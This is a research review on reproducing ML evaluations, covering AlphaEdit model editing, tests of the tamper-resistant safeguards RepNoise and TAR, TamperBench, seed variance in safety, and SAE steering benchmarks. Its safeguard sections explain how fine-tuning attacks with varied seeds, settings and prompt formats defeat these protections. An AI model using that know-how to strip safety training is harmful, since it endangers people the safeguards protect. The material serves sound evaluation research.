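Suresh and Hariharan suggest that around 5,000 edits fill up the available directions. However, at 5,000 edits, all four models scored within two points of 50% on reliability, which is what a coin flip would score under CounterFact's two-answer rule. All except Llama3.2-3B (47.5%) were also within two points of 50% on generalization. For this explanation to hold, four models of different sizes and designs would have had to lose all trace of their edits at the same point.

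GPT-J's recovery is even harder to explain. About 2,590 edits had failed after 5,000 edits, but only about 220 had failed after 10,000. If both figures come from one sequence, the later edits repaired more than 2,300 earlier ones. AlphaEdit has no mechanism for this, because its penalty term holds earlier facts at their current outputs, whether right or wrong. It seems more likely that these were separate runs and that something went wrong in the ones at 5,000. The study leaves open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation.

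Its tests of general ability also conflict with the 5,000-edit results. These tests use F1, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

| Llama3-8B | Unedited | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 6,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| SST (sentiment) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
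| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| XSTest (when to refuse) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After 5,000 edits, the model was supposedly guessing on CounterFact, but it still answered most of these questions well. Between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, its CounterFact reliability rose by 20 points while its general ability collapsed.

The decline in general ability is more believable because it appears across several tests and is mostly gradual. It supports the study's claim that AlphaEdit's protection has a limit, seemingly somewhat above 5,000 edits for Llama3-8B. The fall on XSTest matters for safety. A model that always gives the same response on a balanced two-way test has an average F1 of 0.33, so the edited model probably no longer distinguished requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

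On Llama3.2-3B, the damage came much earlier. After 1,000 edits, SST had fallen from 0.85 to 0.33 and MMLU from 0.54 to 0.16. By 2,000 edits, MMLU was 0.09, yet AlphaEdit still scored 97.5% on CounterFact reliability. Suresh and Hariharan write that none of their models showed the abrupt collapse that earlier methods cause, but Llama3.2-3B did, at an edit count well within the range that Fang and colleagues had tested on other models.

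### A lead that nobody has rerun

The study reran only AlphaEdit, and its appendix contains no results for MEMIT, RECT or any other competing method. It therefore confirms AlphaEdit's scores but not that AlphaEdit outperforms those methods. The only figures for the competing methods under the original protocol come from Fang and colleagues.

Fang and colleagues took the settings for GPT-J and GPT2-XL from the MEMIT paper but had to choose their own for Llama3, which came out after that paper. The size of AlphaEdit's reliability lead over MEMIT differs between Llama3 and the other two models.

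| Model | CounterFact: MEMIT / AlphaEdit | ZsRE: MEMIT / AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 98.6 / 99.8 | 94.9 / 99.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 94.7 / 99.5 | 79.2 / 94.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 65.7 / 98.9 | 34.6 / 94.5 |

AlphaEdit's largest lead over MEMIT is on Llama3, the one model for which MEMIT's developers had never chosen settings. Fang and colleagues don't report searching for better ones, so MEMIT may have been poorly tuned, or it may simply work badly on Llama3. PRUNE is another doubtful baseline. Its code was not public, so they re-implemented it from the paper, and their version scored 0.15% on ZsRE with GPT-J, compared with 86% on CounterFact.

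Yang and colleagues tested both AlphaEdit and MEMIT in their evaluation of LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method from the previous section. On Llama-3, AlphaEdit was more reliable than MEMIT on all three datasets, which supports the original claim for that model. On Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Fang and colleagues had not tested, MEMIT was more reliable on all three.

### Why one paper reports 96.81 and another 2.70

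Suresh and Hariharan report a reliability of 96.81 for AlphaEdit on ZsRE with a Qwen2.5 model, while Yang and colleagues report 2.70 with a larger model from the same family. For Llama3-8B, they report 94.45 and 64.50, respectively. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Rerun of AlphaEdit | LocFT-BF comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Llama model | Llama3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
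| Edits | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Edits per batch | 100 | Tuned, value not stated |
| Scoring | Word by word | WILD (free writing after an instruction, with a judge) |
| End-of-answer token added to each edit | No | Yes |
| Settings for Llama | Official | Official, apart from batch size |
| Settings for Qwen | Layers chosen by rule | Described as official, source for Qwen not stated |

For Llama, scoring could account for nearly the whole 30-point gap. In the step-by-step experiment in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT's score on the same Llama model fell by 26 points when the researchers added an instruction, let the model write freely and used a judge. A fourth change, letting the model decide when to stop, should matter less here because of the added end token. That experiment used single edits and different questions, so the match is only approximate. The extra 1,000 edits probably contributed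 little, because Llama3-8B's general ability was almost intact at 3,000 edits in both papers.

Li and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit, as a baseline for ALOE, and measured a reliability of 0.994 on ZsRE after 1,301 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored by exact match. Strict scoring alone therefore doesn't necessarily lower AlphaEdit's score, at least when the test repeats the edited request. The instruction and the judge may account for much of the loss in the LocFT-BF comparison.

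The scoring rule cannot be the main explanation for AlphaEdit's low score on Qwen, because MEMIT scored 39.57 on the same model under the same rule. AlphaEdit also reduced the model's general ability score from 58.5 to 16.3, while MEMIT reduced it to 47.9. A model as badly damaged as the one AlphaEdit edited scores poorly under the older rule too. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, for instance, ROME scored 2% on ZsRE after breaking Llama3.

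Model size alone is also a weak explanation, because AlphaEdit worked on models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in the original tests. Instruction training doesn't explain the results either. Mistral-7B had no instruction training, yet AlphaEdit scored 3.30 on it and the model's general ability fell from 44.8 to 15.1.

Carried-over settings best explain why AlphaEdit collapsed on Qwen and Mistral in the LocFT-BF comparison but worked on the one model that had official settings. Yang and colleagues kept "all other algorithmic configurations" from the official implementations, but AlphaEdit's repository had none for Qwen or Mistral, and they don't say which layers or cut-off they used. Even so, the rerun shows that settings chosen by a simple rule can work on a smaller Qwen model. The number of edits, the batch size and the end token may also have contributed, since nobody has tested them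 separately on Qwen.

A few runs would decide between these explanations:

1. Make 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the official settings, save the edited model, and score it under both rules. If it gets about 94 under one and 65 under the other, the scoring explains the whole gap.
2. Do the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the layer rule from the rerun. A high word-by-word score and intact general ability would rule out the larger model itself as the cause.
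3. If that run succeeds, continue to 3,000 edits, then repeat it with the end token, with other batch sizes, and with the settings from the LocFT-BF comparison, changing one thing at a time.
4. If it fails, vary the layers and the eigenvalue cut-off. Comparing the edited layer's output with the original's on preserved keys would show directly whether the projection still protects them.
5. Give MEMIT the same number of attempts on the same model.

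Yang and colleagues report 10.55 seconds per AlphaEdit edit on Qwen2.5-7B, so each run of 2,000 edits would take about six hours, plus testing.

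## Comparing against released weights

AlphaEdit's code computes an edit in seconds, so researchers can rerun it on other models. Other methods need a long training run before anyone can test them. Their developers often publish the trained weights, and researchers who need a baseline download these instead of repeating the training.

One reason to compare against released weights is that reproducing a method can take a lot of compute. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) thank the Center for AI Safety for "significant compute resources", which many other groups lack. The other reason is that nobody can blame a bad score on a bug in a re-implementation.

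A released model's score depends on its base model, its training data and when training stopped, as well as the method. Its developers may also have meant it for a different domain, and they probably chose its settings with their own test in mind. If one downloaded model scores ten points higher than another on a third party's test, any of these differences could be the reason.

### MEND and its practice edits

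This problem arose early in model editing, with trained editor networks such as MEND, whose scores depend on their training data. When Meng and colleagues compared ROME with MEND in 2022, they tested one MEND network trained on ordinary text and others they trained on ZsRE and CounterFact.

On ZsRE with GPT2-XL, whether MEND or ROME generalized better depended on MEND's training data. When trained on ordinary text, MEND gave the new answer to 65.3% of rephrased questions, about 23 points below ROME's 88.1%. When trained on ZsRE, it reached 99.3%, about 11 points above ROME. Two papers that each tested a different one of these versions would have reached opposite conclusions.

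On CounterFact, retraining made MEND worse overall. Its generalization rose from 65.4% to 97.0%, but its locality fell from 37.9% to 5.5%, and the harmonic mean of the three standard measures dropped from 57.9 to 14.9, compared with 89.2 for ROME. Training on the benchmark's own dataset is therefore not always an advantage, and a careful comparison reports results with and without retraining, as Meng and colleagues did.

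### Two safeguards tested as released

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can weaken its safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods intended to make safeguards withstand further training.

RepNoise (Rosati et al., 2024) trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions and answers resembles random noise. The released model is based on Llama-2-7B-Chat and should still refuse harmful requests even after someone trains it on harmful examples.

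TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, has two stages. The first disrupts the model's internal activity on text about a dangerous subject, in this case biological weapons. The second simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks gain little. If θ stands for the weights, the second stage minimises

α · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + β · L_retain(θ)

The first term averages a loss over simulated attacks. This loss is low when the attacked model still can't predict the dangerous text. The second term is the ordinary training loss on harmless text. The released model is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

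To test such a safeguard, an evaluator fine-tunes the protected model and measures what changes. The measure is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 for RepNoise and accuracy on WMDP-Bio for TAR. WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and guessing would score 25%.

In a test of a safeguard, the attack has the same role as the older method in an editing paper. A safeguard looks good when the attack fails, so a badly coded or poorly tuned attack makes the safeguard look better than it is, just as a badly coded version of ROME does for later editing methods.

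### Five seeds instead of one

Qi and colleagues first repeated the original experiments with the released weights and the developers' code, and reproduced the published scores. The RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always picked the model's most probable next token, so every run gave the same result.

They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat given the same attack without RepNoise.

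The TAR code set the data to be shuffled, but a library function it called afterwards could undo the shuffling or fix the seed. Qi and colleagues therefore shuffled the data beforehand and repeated three of the original attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of five seeds exceeded 60% accuracy for all three attacks. The model's accuracy before TAR was 71%.

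All the published scores fell within the range of the new runs, so they accurately described a single run. But one run is weak evidence about a safeguard that has to hold every time. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent run, it succeeds at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A safeguard that fails in 20% of runs would pass a single-run test 80% of the time, but would pass five runs in a row only 33% of the time.

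The best way to summarise results across seeds therefore depends on the claim. An average suits a comparison of two editing methods, since users of either will get a typical result. For a claim that a safeguard resists attack, the worst run matters more because an attacker can try again.

### New code, settings and scoring

Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The attacks became more consistent. RepNoise now did no better than the undefended model, and TAR's results varied less between seeds.

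Faults in the original RepNoise code may explain part of this. The code computed the training loss on the prompt and padding (filler that brings texts to the same length) as well as the answer. Training on the prompt had also weakened the fine-tuning baselines that Gangadhar and Stratos corrected. The paper's main text attributes the difference only to the trainer, but its appendix also lists a change in how the model generated answers, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

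Another problem was that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack RepNoise. Qi and colleagues kept this split in their main experiments to stay close to the original. They then repeated the test with separate data for the attack (4,986 examples) and the test (699 questions), and again found no significant difference between RepNoise and the undefended model.

For TAR, they also made a small change to the training settings. With about the same amount of computing, the attack then succeeded consistently, whereas the original version had sometimes failed. The original evaluation covered 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same dataset and differed only in their settings.

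Tamirisa and colleagues themselves also found that two of the 28 attacks largely defeated TAR, but their main table hides this weakness by giving the average over all 28. Suppose a safeguard holds accuracy at 25% against 26 attacks and lets it rise to 65% against the other two. The average is 27.9%, which looks like nearly complete protection.

Even before any attack, the usual WMDP-Bio test understated how much knowledge the first released version of TAR had kept. The test checks which of the four answer letters has the highest probability under the model, and TAR scored 24.0%, about what guessing would give. Adding the special token that normally starts a Llama 3 input raised the score to 39.8%. The score exceeded 45% when Qi and colleagues used the full chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the whole answer.

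### One method, two released models

After Qi and colleagues finished testing this version, the TAR developers released a second one. They explained that the harmless text used to train the first version was contaminated with biology text, so the training preserved some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. Qi and colleagues used the second version for most of their published results, at the developers' request, but also reported results for the first.

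| Measure, before any attack | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, standard format | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| WMDP-Bio, with start token | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

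The second version no longer reveals more knowledge when the prompt format changes. However, it often answers harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, which is why its answers have such high perplexity. Both versions lost most of their mathematical ability and complied with more harmful requests in general than the original model.

These two models come from the same developers and use the same method and base model, but one fulfils 58% of the harmful requests and the other 32%. If a paper reports a result for "TAR" without naming the version, readers can't tell which model it tested. The prompt format can matter just as much. Adding the start token lowers version 2's HumanEval score from 21.1 to zero but hardly changes the original model's. For most of the ability and refusal tests, Qi and colleagues tried prompts with and without this token and reported whichever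 result was better for the model, so the choice of format didn't put TAR at a disadvantage.

### Which claims remain

Qi and colleagues checked their re-implementations with both groups of developers, and they report no withdrawn claims. The closest thing to a reply is the second version of TAR, which addressed one of the problems, but the main attack results already use that version.

Some of the original papers limited their claims. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that high learning rates could defeat RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues call TAR the first method that is "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". The rerun shows that even this limited claim depended on the seed.

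Qi and colleagues also question the claim that these methods remove knowledge. For both safeguards, training on data that doesn't contain the knowledge largely restored the lost performance, which should not happen if the knowledge were gone. The researchers advise developers to use the word "unlearning" carefully and to specify which attacks a safeguard should withstand.

Released weights were the right choice for this purpose. The developers had presented these models as evidence of durable protection, so a failure of the same models counts directly against that evidence. If Qi and colleagues had retrained the models, readers could have blamed the failure on poor training. But the results do not show that either approach is hopeless, and Qi and colleagues say that better versions may be possible. The results also do not show which method is better, because the models have different base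 models and purposes and were tested differently.

### The same search for every model

Comparing safeguards requires a common test. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides one and applies it to 21 open-weight models. It cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while independent tests show that the best methods withstand several hundred.

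For eight of its nine attacks, TamperBench automatically tries 40 combinations of settings on each model. The ninth would take too much compute to search. The result for each attack is the highest harmfulness score among the combinations where the model loses no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1 and also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is. Without the 10% limit, the search can pick a model that agrees to everything but is no longer capable enough to help an attacker. In one unrestricted search, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

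Five of the 21 models are released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences. The worst attack reached a harmfulness of 0.88 on the undefended model, 0.76 with TAR, and 0.87 with CRL, a method that separates the model's internal activity on harmful prompts from that on harmless ones. By this measure, TAR is better than CRL.

The released TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while CRL and the undefended model scored about 0.45. A less capable model writes less specific and less convincing harmful answers, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may just be lost ability. Lost ability can't explain all of it, because the attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

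It is also unclear which kind of TAR model Hossain and colleagues tested. Tamirisa and colleagues made one kind to restrict weapons knowledge and another to refuse harmful requests, and the name "Llama-3-8B-TAR" fits either. TamperBench measures refusal, so if Hossain and colleagues tested a model meant to restrict knowledge, they judged it on a task it was not trained for.

### Retraining seven defences

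Hossain and colleagues also retrained seven defences, including TAR and CRL, on the same three base models, using the default settings from the original papers where possible. Four of the seven changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on the two instruction-trained models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.

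Hossain and colleagues used the same base models, so they could train a control for CTRL, a defence that rewrites the training data. CTRL reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.4 to 0.08. The control, trained on the same mixture of data without the rewriting, scored just as badly, so the damage came from the training data or settings rather than from the rewriting. With only a released CTRL model, readers would probably have blamed the method.

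Retraining has its own risks. Hossain and colleagues ran CTRL for 5 passes over the data instead of the 50 in the original paper, because 50 made the model forget too much. Their version of RSN-Tune, another defence, showed no benefit in their checks, and neither did the original code. CRL had an advantage because two of its developers, Simko and Jin, also worked on TamperBench.

Default settings can also make a defence look weaker than it is. To test this, Hossain and colleagues ran a 30-trial search over the settings of two defences, Booster and a second implementation of TAR. They chose the settings that best withstood a weakened attack, then searched for the best attack on each tuned model, because a defence tuned against one attack might not withstand others.

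| Defence and model | Harmfulness after weak attack, default settings | After tuning the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Under the weak attack, tuning improved Booster by 0.49 on one model and 0.15 on another, so tuning could easily change a ranking made at default settings. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with both defences, tuned or not. Hossain and colleagues tuned only two of the seven defences, so their experiment can't re-rank all seven. The results suggest that better settings alone would not make these two effective against a strong attack, but might make them useful against a weaker one.

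### 150 models from two starting points

A released model also comes from a single training run. Another seed might have produced a safer or less safe model, and measuring the difference requires retraining.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this variation for ordinary fine-tuning. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless instructions, with five seeds each, and saved the weights after each of five passes over the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training the Llama model on its own answers to the same instructions. They tested each checkpoint with 440 harmful requests and recorded the share that it fulfilled.

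In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of this difference came from randomness in how the models write their answers, since scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times. In one example, a model criticised the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on a later one.

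A range of 9 points over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. Scores on some ordinary language tasks vary about as much. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 for one small task, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. For one of the most stable tasks, the standard deviation is only about 0.3 points.

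With a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a 5-point lead between two released models would be weak evidence that one method is better. With five training runs per method, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Most of the cases in the study by Fraser and colleagues had standard deviations below 4 points, and larger models may behave differently, so these figures illustrate the risk but do not give a general margin of error.

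Publishing the seed helps others reproduce a model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get the same one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which training runs diverged even with every seed fixed, because some hardware operations don't always give the same result. It also cites a 2026 study by Larsen in which randomness in generating answers changed whether a model refused or complied on about a quarter of prompts, on average.

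### When to retrain

Released weights are enough if the claim is about a particular model. Someone deciding whether to deploy the second TAR model needs to know how that model behaves, which they can't learn from an average over retrained versions. Released weights are also enough to refute a developer's claim about the model, as Qi and colleagues did.

When the claim is that one method beats another, retraining both on a common base model is fairer than comparing released weights. This matters most when the released models have different base models or purposes, or when one of them was trained on data that overlaps with the test set. Researchers should train both methods on the same harmless data with several seeds, tune both as far as their budget allows, and include a model that had the same training without either method.

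Researchers should also use the released weights to check their own work. If they retrain the older method on its original base model and get a much lower score than the released version, they may have made a mistake, or the released version may have come from a lucky run. Reporting both scores lets readers see the gap.

If retraining is too expensive, they can compare each released model with its own unmodified base model and report the change in safety and ability. This removes some of the effect of different starting points, but the conclusion still has to be about the released models. A paper that relies on them should state:

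- the exact version and its date, and whether the developers recommended it
- its base model, training data and intended purpose, including any overlap with the test data
- the scores of the unmodified base model on the same tests
- the prompt format, including any start token, and how the answers were generated and scored
- the number of test runs, with the average and the worst result
- how many settings the researchers tried for each attack and for their own method

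## Steering: a benchmark result and its rebuttal

Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, is another set of released weights that researchers use unchanged. Two groups used it to test steering and reached different conclusions, mainly because they used different parts of it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that a benchmark understated how well sparse autoencoders perform compared with simpler methods. If they are right, the comparison was unfair to the more complicated method, whereas in model editing researchers had neglected the simple one, fine-tuning.

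### Adding a direction

At a given layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, x. To steer the model, the experimenter replaces x with x + αv, where v is a fixed direction and α is the strength. The later layers then use the new value, and the model's weights don't change. With a suitable v, the model writes more about a concept such as baseball. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the model may repeat one word endlessly.

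The simplest way to find v is DiffMean, which subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This requires labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a large stock of directions without any. It is a small network that learns to copy x through a wide middle layer z in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁), x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here σ sets low values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching row of W₂ is its direction. The SAEs in Jørgensen and Hansen's main test have about 131,000 features per layer, of which 10 or 11 are active on an average token.

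Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, but training does not identify that concept. Neuronpedia, a public website, provides labels that a language model generated from the texts that activate each feature most.

To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen set one feature z_f to a value α and add back the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, the result is x + (α − z_f)d, where d is the feature's direction. Steering with an SAE is therefore much like steering with DiffMean, and the main difference is where the direction comes from.

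### The AxBench result

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, the model had to follow 10 sampled ordinary instructions while working the concept into each answer.

A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. In Jørgensen and Hansen's later test, for example, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. In the same test, a model steered towards China wrote a guide to Beijing when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and scored 0.

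The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Where the change comes from | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written request to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | A trained change to the activity | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | A trained add-on to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | A trained direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | A difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
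| SAE | The direction of the labelled feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

SAEs came last in this table, though at layer 31 they trailed DiffMean by only 0.018. The comparison also included Wu et al.'s own method, ReFT-r1, which they introduced in the same paper.

Prompting no longer has the top score in every *AxBench* setting. A November 2025 copy of the leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository lists HyperSteer at 1.091 for layer 20 of the 9B model, slightly above prompting.

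### Features that detect and features that act

A Neuronpedia label describes the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the text the feature produces. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the example of a feature that responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". This feature would therefore be the wrong choice for making a model write "primary".

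They therefore proposed an output score. To compute it, they amplify a feature while the model reads a neutral prompt and measure the resulting probability of the words most closely tied to the feature's direction. This takes one pass through the model and no labelled examples. They then reran the SAE part of AxBench with and without the features that scored low.

| SAE result on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
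|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares the last row with the first. Within their own rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 appeared before they filtered anything. They suggest that this earlier gain may come from different instructions (Wu et al. did not release theirs) or an unstable judge. Either could have raised the other methods' scores too, but Arad and colleagues copied those scores from AxBench.

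Filtering also changes the test, because removing a feature also removes its concept. Suppose an SAE scores 0.60 on 100 concepts and 0.08 on the other 400. Its average is 0.18, and a perfect filter would raise it to 0.60. A LoRA that scores 0.60 on all 500 would then look equal, although it works for five times as many concepts.

*From Input to Output* (2026) handles this better by plotting the score against coverage, the share of concepts kept. On 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, the area under this curve was 23.2% higher with the paper's own filter than with no filter, and 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter. The output-score filter therefore scored about 6% lower than no filter on this measure. It may work better on the 9B model, but its benefit is less certain than it appeared from the 2025 results.

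### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia labels altogether. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure matches features to tags in four steps:

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts the tag.
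2. Score how well these predictions match the real tags, using the best of 19 thresholds for each pair of feature and tag.
3. Drop tags with too few posts (the cut-off is 50) and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best remaining pairs in each forum.

The matching score is a variant of F1:

2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature flags, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it flags. π is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so each false positive counts about ten times.

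Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One feature is active on 60 of them and on 5 other posts, while a second is active on 90 of them and on 60 other posts. Their ordinary F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.72. Under the variant they are 0.57 and 0.23, so the first feature, which is rarely active on other posts, scores much higher.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each pair, using 20 instructions and 20 strengths. They chose the strength separately for each pair and scored it on instructions they hadn't used to choose it. They tuned the procedure only on layer 32 and seven forums, which left layer 17 and four forums as a fair check.

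### Near LoRA, below prompting

According to the paper's title, sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the abstract describes them as "close to on par" with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen present their steering scores only in charts, so there is no table to resolve the difference. On several forums, they describe the results as level with AxBench's LoRA scores (0.602 and 0.580 in the table above) and still below prompting.

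The title's claim therefore holds only against weaker baselines. A score near 0.6 is far above DiffMean's in AxBench but no higher than LoRA's, and prompting is simpler than either method. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging how well SAEs capture a model's concepts, but someone who just wants a model to talk about baseball has no reason to ignore the advantage.

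Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where it was measured on different concepts and layers, and did not train a LoRA on their own. Their concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels, so LoRA might have scored higher too.

There is stronger evidence that the new labels are better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's, so their setup did not inflate SAE scores in general, whereas the rerun by Arad and colleagues may have. With the new labels, SAEs also nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. Easier concepts alone would not explain this, because they should help both methods.

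The choice of features seems to matter, as well as their labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the Neuronpedia labels, steering still worked better with the features their procedure had selected than with random features. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest another reason for AxBench's low scores, that it used a single steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper contradicts this. They also found cases where the judge missed the concept. For example, it gave a zero to a model steered towards Spain that had written a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, students rated some outputs higher than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

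The result may not carry over to other models. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well using a different collection of SAEs.

### A repair or another method

Supervised selection looks like a repair if the SAE itself is the method. It leaves the trained network and the way of steering unchanged, and corrects feature labels that a language model had guessed from the wrong evidence. The other methods in AxBench, DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and LoRA among them, already learned each concept from texts with and without it, so giving the SAE labelled examples reduces its disadvantage in information.

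But a main attraction of SAEs is that they find concepts without labels. Someone with thousands of posts tagged "baseball" could compute a DiffMean direction from them and would not need an SAE. A result that depends on supervised labels does not support the claim that unsupervised features are useful for steering.

AxBench had already tested a supervised variant, SAE-A, which uses labelled examples to pick the feature that best detects each concept. It scored 0.186 and 0.143 on the 9B model, almost the same as the ordinary SAE, so labels alone were not enough to raise the score. SAE-A had to include a feature for every concept on the list, however poor the best match was. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 best matches in each forum, which excluded concepts without a good feature.

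The most serious obstacle to comparing Jørgensen and Hansen's result with AxBench's is that they took their test concepts from the method being tested. Better labels and features can count as improvements to the method, but taking the concepts from it changes the question. AxBench tested whether a method can steer towards a concept that someone else has named, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether an SAE contains some features that steer as their labels predict.

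AxBench's result and the rebuttal are compatible. AxBench supports the practical advice not to expect a feature picked by its Neuronpedia label to steer as well as a prompt or fine-tuning, but it does not show that the SAE lacks good directions. The rebuttal shows that the SAE has some good directions and that they can be found with labelled data. Although this is useful to researchers who want to know what a feature represents, it does not show that an SAE is the best use of that data.

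A repair is best distinguished from a new method by what the user has to supply. The output score needs no data about the concept, so an SAE with this filter is still an unsupervised method, provided the results include the number of concepts the filter removed. An SAE with labels from tagged posts is a supervised method, and the natural comparisons are DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and LoRA trained on the same posts. The AxBench leaderboard lists the filtered and unfiltered SAE in separate rows, which sensibly avoids the argument over which one is the real baseline.

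### Equal labels and equal tuning

To settle what SAEs add, researchers would have to choose the concepts before looking at any features. They would give every supervised method the same tagged posts, layers and number of settings to try, counting steering strength as a setting. The same judge would then score all methods on the same new instructions, and the main result would be each method's average score over all the concepts. A separate curve of score against coverage could show how well each method does on the concepts that suit it best.

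DiffMean would be the most informative baseline, because it also adds a single direction but computes it directly from the labels. If the SAE feature steered better than a DiffMean direction computed from the same posts, the SAE would have contributed something beyond the labels; otherwise, the labels would explain the result. The comparison should also include an SAE with automatic labels and no tagged posts, to test the original unsupervised claim.

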